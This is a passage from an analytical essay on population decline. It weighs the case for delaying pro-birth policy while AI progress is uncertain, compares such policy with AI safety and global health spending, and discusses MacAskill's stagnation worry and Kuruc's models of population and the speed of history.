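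The comparison supports research over hasty policy, but climate scientists already knew the cause of their problem. The chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide long before the 1960s. Nobody has an equivalent account of falling birth rates, and Spears says that ten people who confidently claim to know the cause will probably give ten different answers. The climate history can also be an argument against delay, because emissions continued during the six decades of learning. And there may be less time than Spears assumes, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak around 2056.

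Waiting has a large advantage because it lets people find out what AI can do. Suppose a program to stabilize the population costs 30 units and brings benefits of 100 if AI never replaces researchers, but nothing if it does. If *p* is the probability that AI replaces them, starting now is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 30 on average. Society could instead wait twenty years, learn whether AI will replace researchers, and pay for the program only if it won't. Spears and Geruso estimate that each decade of delay makes the eventual stable population 8% smaller, so two decades might reduce the benefits to about 85. Waiting is then worth (85 − 30)(1 − *p*) on average.

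In this invented example, waiting is better than starting now whenever *p* is above one third. With *p* at 20%, starting now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 44. At 50%, starting now is worth 20 and waiting 27.5. At 90%, starting now loses 20 and waiting gains 5.5.

That calculation applies only to the ideas case. Progress in AI will not settle whether adding a good life makes the world better, so people who believe it does have less to learn by waiting, and they still lose the same 8% for each decade they wait.

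Delay could also do more harm than this if low birth rates reinforce themselves. Spears suggested on Hear This Idea that they might, because having a larger family becomes harder once people expect small ones and organize society around them. In Old Town Alexandria, Virginia, many shops cater to dogs but it is hard to buy a baby carriage, an example Pethokoukis took from Jonathan Last's book about low birth rates. As countries and religious groups come to resemble each other, there are also fewer large families to imitate. Even in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorer states, young women say they want an average of 1.9 children. Moorhouse suggested that an older electorate might also vote for transfers from the young to the old, making parenthood even less attractive. Spears was less sure, since voters do not always follow their economic interests.

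There is little evidence for such a trap. To measure how much people copy their friends, researchers need something that changes the friends' births without directly affecting anyone else's. Someone in a group that includes Spears proposed using tornadoes, but a tornado also directly affects the people who might do the copying. Lifetime births have not recovered in any of 26 countries, which is consistent with a trap but equally consistent with the alternatives to parenthood continuing to improve.

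These explanations lead to different policies. If low birth rates are a trap, one large push might restore them for good, and it would be easier to make early. If the average fell from 1.6 children to 1.4 while governments waited, they would need to raise it by 0.6 instead of 0.4 to reach 2. But if people are choosing ever better alternatives to parenthood, support would have to continue indefinitely whenever it began, so governments would have less reason to hurry.

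Finding out which explanation is right would cost little compared with any serious attempt to raise births, and an early answer is more useful than a late one. Kuruc warns that complacency about population decline may be counterproductive. That is a good argument for research even if *p* is high, but it does not yet justify large subsidies.

### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

In 2022, some longtermists compared faster population growth with their usual priorities as uses of money. They concluded that its benefits were real but orders of magnitude smaller, partly because artificial people might eventually make human birth rates unimportant. They also found a more direct way to obtain each of the other benefits.

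They proposed putting more people into research for economic growth. About 1% of Americans do such work, and if that share grew by 2% a year, it would take 90 years to reach 6%. They preferred to help people survive a catastrophe with refuges and foods they could still produce afterward, and to prevent one by paying safety researchers. They did not compare costs, and they acknowledged that very cheap ways of raising births, perhaps in developing countries, could change their minds.

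The ranking relies on the idea that preventing extinction does far more for the future than almost anything else. Alexandrie and Eden dispute this in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*. According to the summary *is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, they accept the ethics behind the idea but question the usual assumption that the population would return to its earlier path after any catastrophe short of extinction. If it would not, other changes to population can also last.

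The expected number of future lives is the chance of survival multiplied by the number of people who would then live, so a 1% increase in either factor has the same effect. Alexandrie and Eden find that in standard population models, some other interventions are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

Low birth rates are a reason to doubt a rebound. If a population with 1.6 children per two adults lost half its members in a war, it would keep shrinking from that lower level unless the war changed how many children people had. But lasting effects are less likely if AI transforms how populations grow, so the dispute again depends on *p*.

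Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, debated depopulation in 2025. One participant thought it deserved more attention than most political topics, but did not want to move money to it from AI safety, animal welfare or global poverty. Another expected that if depopulation was a real problem by 2100, people would be able to deal with it then.

A rough comparison shows how much depends on what each program can achieve. Suppose a safety program reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, that saves 8.3 million of the people alive today. In the earlier example, another 30 billion people are born if the population shrinks, so the program also protects 30 million future lives. Stabilization adds 70 billion lives over a thousand years. A demographic program would therefore match the safety program if it had about a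 1 in 1,800 chance of achieving stabilization.

If an additional life counts for only a tenth as much as an existing one, the required chance rises to about one in 620, and if it counts for nothing, no chance is high enough. Nobody knows what either kind of program could accomplish, so the large number of lives at stake does not settle which kind should rank higher.

AI safety and population stabilization differ more clearly in timing. Safety work has to be done before dangerous AI arrives, whereas delaying stabilization by a decade does fairly little harm. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a decade or two therefore has good reason to give the next dollar to AI safety.

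The comparison with global health is less favorable to subsidies for births. Suppose a government pays $3,000 for every birth and this raises the number of births by 1%. It makes 101 payments for each additional child, at a cost of $303,000. If a health charity could prevent a child's death for $5,000, the same sum would save about 60 children. The subsidy also helps the other 100 families, who can use the money. But the 60 children could grow up to be workers, researchers and customers, so the health program provides some of the same economic benefits as additional births.

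### Stuck at a dangerous level of technology

MacAskill gives a different reason to worry about depopulation in *What We Owe the Future*. If economic growth stops, humanity might get stuck at a stage where it can destroy itself but has not yet developed adequate defenses. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, describes the worry as stagnation prolonging a period of high existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential).

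MacAskill gives the example of a world that never got beyond the technology of the 1920s. It would have kept burning fossil fuels, with no good replacement, until they ran out. Today the danger might come from engineered diseases that people know how to make but not stop.

The length of the dangerous period matters even if the yearly risk is small. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 10% chance of destroying itself if the period lasts a century, and about a 63% chance if it lasts a thousand years.

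MacAskill also expects that values after a long stagnation would probably be worse than today's, partly because growth has tended to accompany moral progress. He put the chance of stagnation this century at about 35%. The longtermists who ranked population growth in 2022 thought 5–20% was more reasonable. They also noted that a stagnant society could ban a dangerous technology, as governments have done with human cloning, although giving up fossil fuels in the 1920s would have been much harder.

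Population decline could cause this kind of stagnation only if research still needed people. AI that did the research would keep progress going and might shorten the dangerous period, though it could also create new dangers. MacAskill's argument is strongest if AI stops advancing partway. For example, an AI system might help terrorists design a virus but be unable to run the trials and factories that a vaccine requires. If people could do that work, a shortage of them would be dangerous as well as expensive.

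Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technologies together usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the near term. Faster progress means humanity spends less time at each level of technology. A richer society is also willing to give up more income for safety, so the yearly risk can rise at first and later fall.

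If a stage of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts 300 years, the total risk is 26%. Doubling the speed of progress cuts the stage to 150 years and the total risk to 14%. The reduction depends on the risk building up over time. Faster progress does not reduce a risk that comes from making a particular invention.

### Whether more people would only speed up history

Kuruc has developed that second possibility with the economist Loren Fryxell. In his simplest example, humanity needs 200 billion lives' worth of progress to reach a technology so dangerous that extinction soon follows. About 120 billion people have been born so far, which leaves 80 billion. Those births would take about 570 years at 140 million a year, or about 1,140 years at half that rate. The same number of people live in both cases, and their lives are equally good on average, so a larger population only makes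 extinction come sooner.

The full argument, in Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, challenges the ideas case even if no fatal technology exists. It starts from the same idea production function that Jones uses. With λ = 1, a fixed share of people in research and *a* constant, the equation gives

*A*^β = *A*₀^β + β*a* × (years of research done so far).

Here one year of research means one researcher working for one year. Knowledge depends on the total research people have done, not on how long it took or how many of them worked at once.

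Kuruc illustrates this with 20 billion people who each live for 100 years, and an invention that takes a trillion years of human life to produce. If half live in one century and half in the next, the invention arrives when the first century ends, so only the second 10 billion people have it, for their whole lives. If all 20 billion live at the same time, it arrives after 50 years, and everyone has it for half their life. In both cases, people live a total of a trillion years without the invention and a trillion with it.

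He applies the same reasoning to a remark by the economist Edmund Phelps, who said he would not halve the population throughout history for fear of losing Mozart. A smaller population would probably have waited longer for a Mozart, but fewer people would have lived during the wait.

This does not contradict the estimate by Budolfson, Kuruc and colleagues that stabilization makes people in 2200 more productive. That estimate compares people living in the same year, whereas Kuruc compares people at the same place in the order of human lives. Someone with an incurable disease today has good reason to prefer faster progress. In Kuruc's accounting, that person's gain comes with a loss to people who would otherwise have lived later, after the cure.

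The exact balance requires λ to be 1. A larger population leaves each person with less knowledge than someone at the same place in a smaller population's history if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that λ is below 1, and with more if they benefit enough from working together to push λ above 1. A larger population also does better if societies lose knowledge over time, because its people live closer in time to the discoveries they use. With λ = ¾, Kuruc finds that larger populations make each person worse off if 0.1% of knowledge disappears every year and better off if 0.3% does, but nobody can currently measure the loss precisely enough to distinguish these rates.

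All this holds the total number of lives fixed. Depopulation may change that total, and the effect then depends on what eventually ends humanity.

| What ends humanity | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|
| An outside event on a fixed date, such as an asteroid strike | Helps: more people live, and average income is at least as high |
| A fatal technology | Average income stays the same. More people live if λ is below 1, the same number if λ is 1, and fewer if λ is above 1 or knowledge decays |
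| A danger that grows with each year of human life, such as a rogue individual | The same number of people live. They are poorer if λ is below 1, no different if λ is 1, and richer if λ is above 1 or knowledge decays |
| Dangers that technology reduces | Helps: more people live, and they are richer |
| Crowding, such as an ecological collapse | Could help or harm |
| Birth rates that stay too low | Helps: more people live, and they are richer |

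When crowding raises the yearly risk, doubling the population increases the total number of lives if the risk less than doubles, and reduces it if the risk more than doubles.

The last row describes the Empty Planet. Kuruc agrees with Jones that a shrinking population ends up with less knowledge, but he thinks the emphasis should be on extinction, because growth stops only when nobody is left to have new ideas.

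Natural disasters are probably not the main threat. Kuruc cites a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts on particular risks at 6%. Both groups attributed only 0.004 percentage points to natural causes. This makes the rows on human-made dangers more relevant, and Kuruc considers a neutral effect the single most likely case. But several of the other cases favor more people, so he concludes that larger populations will probably increase the expected number of lives. In 2025, he rated his agreement that depopulation is bad at 60%.

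The fatal-technology case assumes that such a technology exists and that people will use it whatever precautions they take. A larger population could still help if the additional people also improved those precautions, or if defenses arrived before the weapons. Kuruc's example shows that growth in knowledge is not automatically beneficial, but not that humanity is on course for a fatal invention.

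Kuruc gives advanced AI as an example of a fatal technology that a larger population might invent sooner. This objection to a larger population largely disappears if machines do the inventing, which corresponds to λ = 0 in his equations. Even at λ = ¾, doubling the population makes research only 1.68 times as fast, so the number of people born before the fatal invention would rise from 80 billion to 95 billion. At λ = 0, population size doesn't affect the date of the invention. If that date were 200 years away, 28 billion more people would be born at 140 million births a year, and 14 billion at half that rate.
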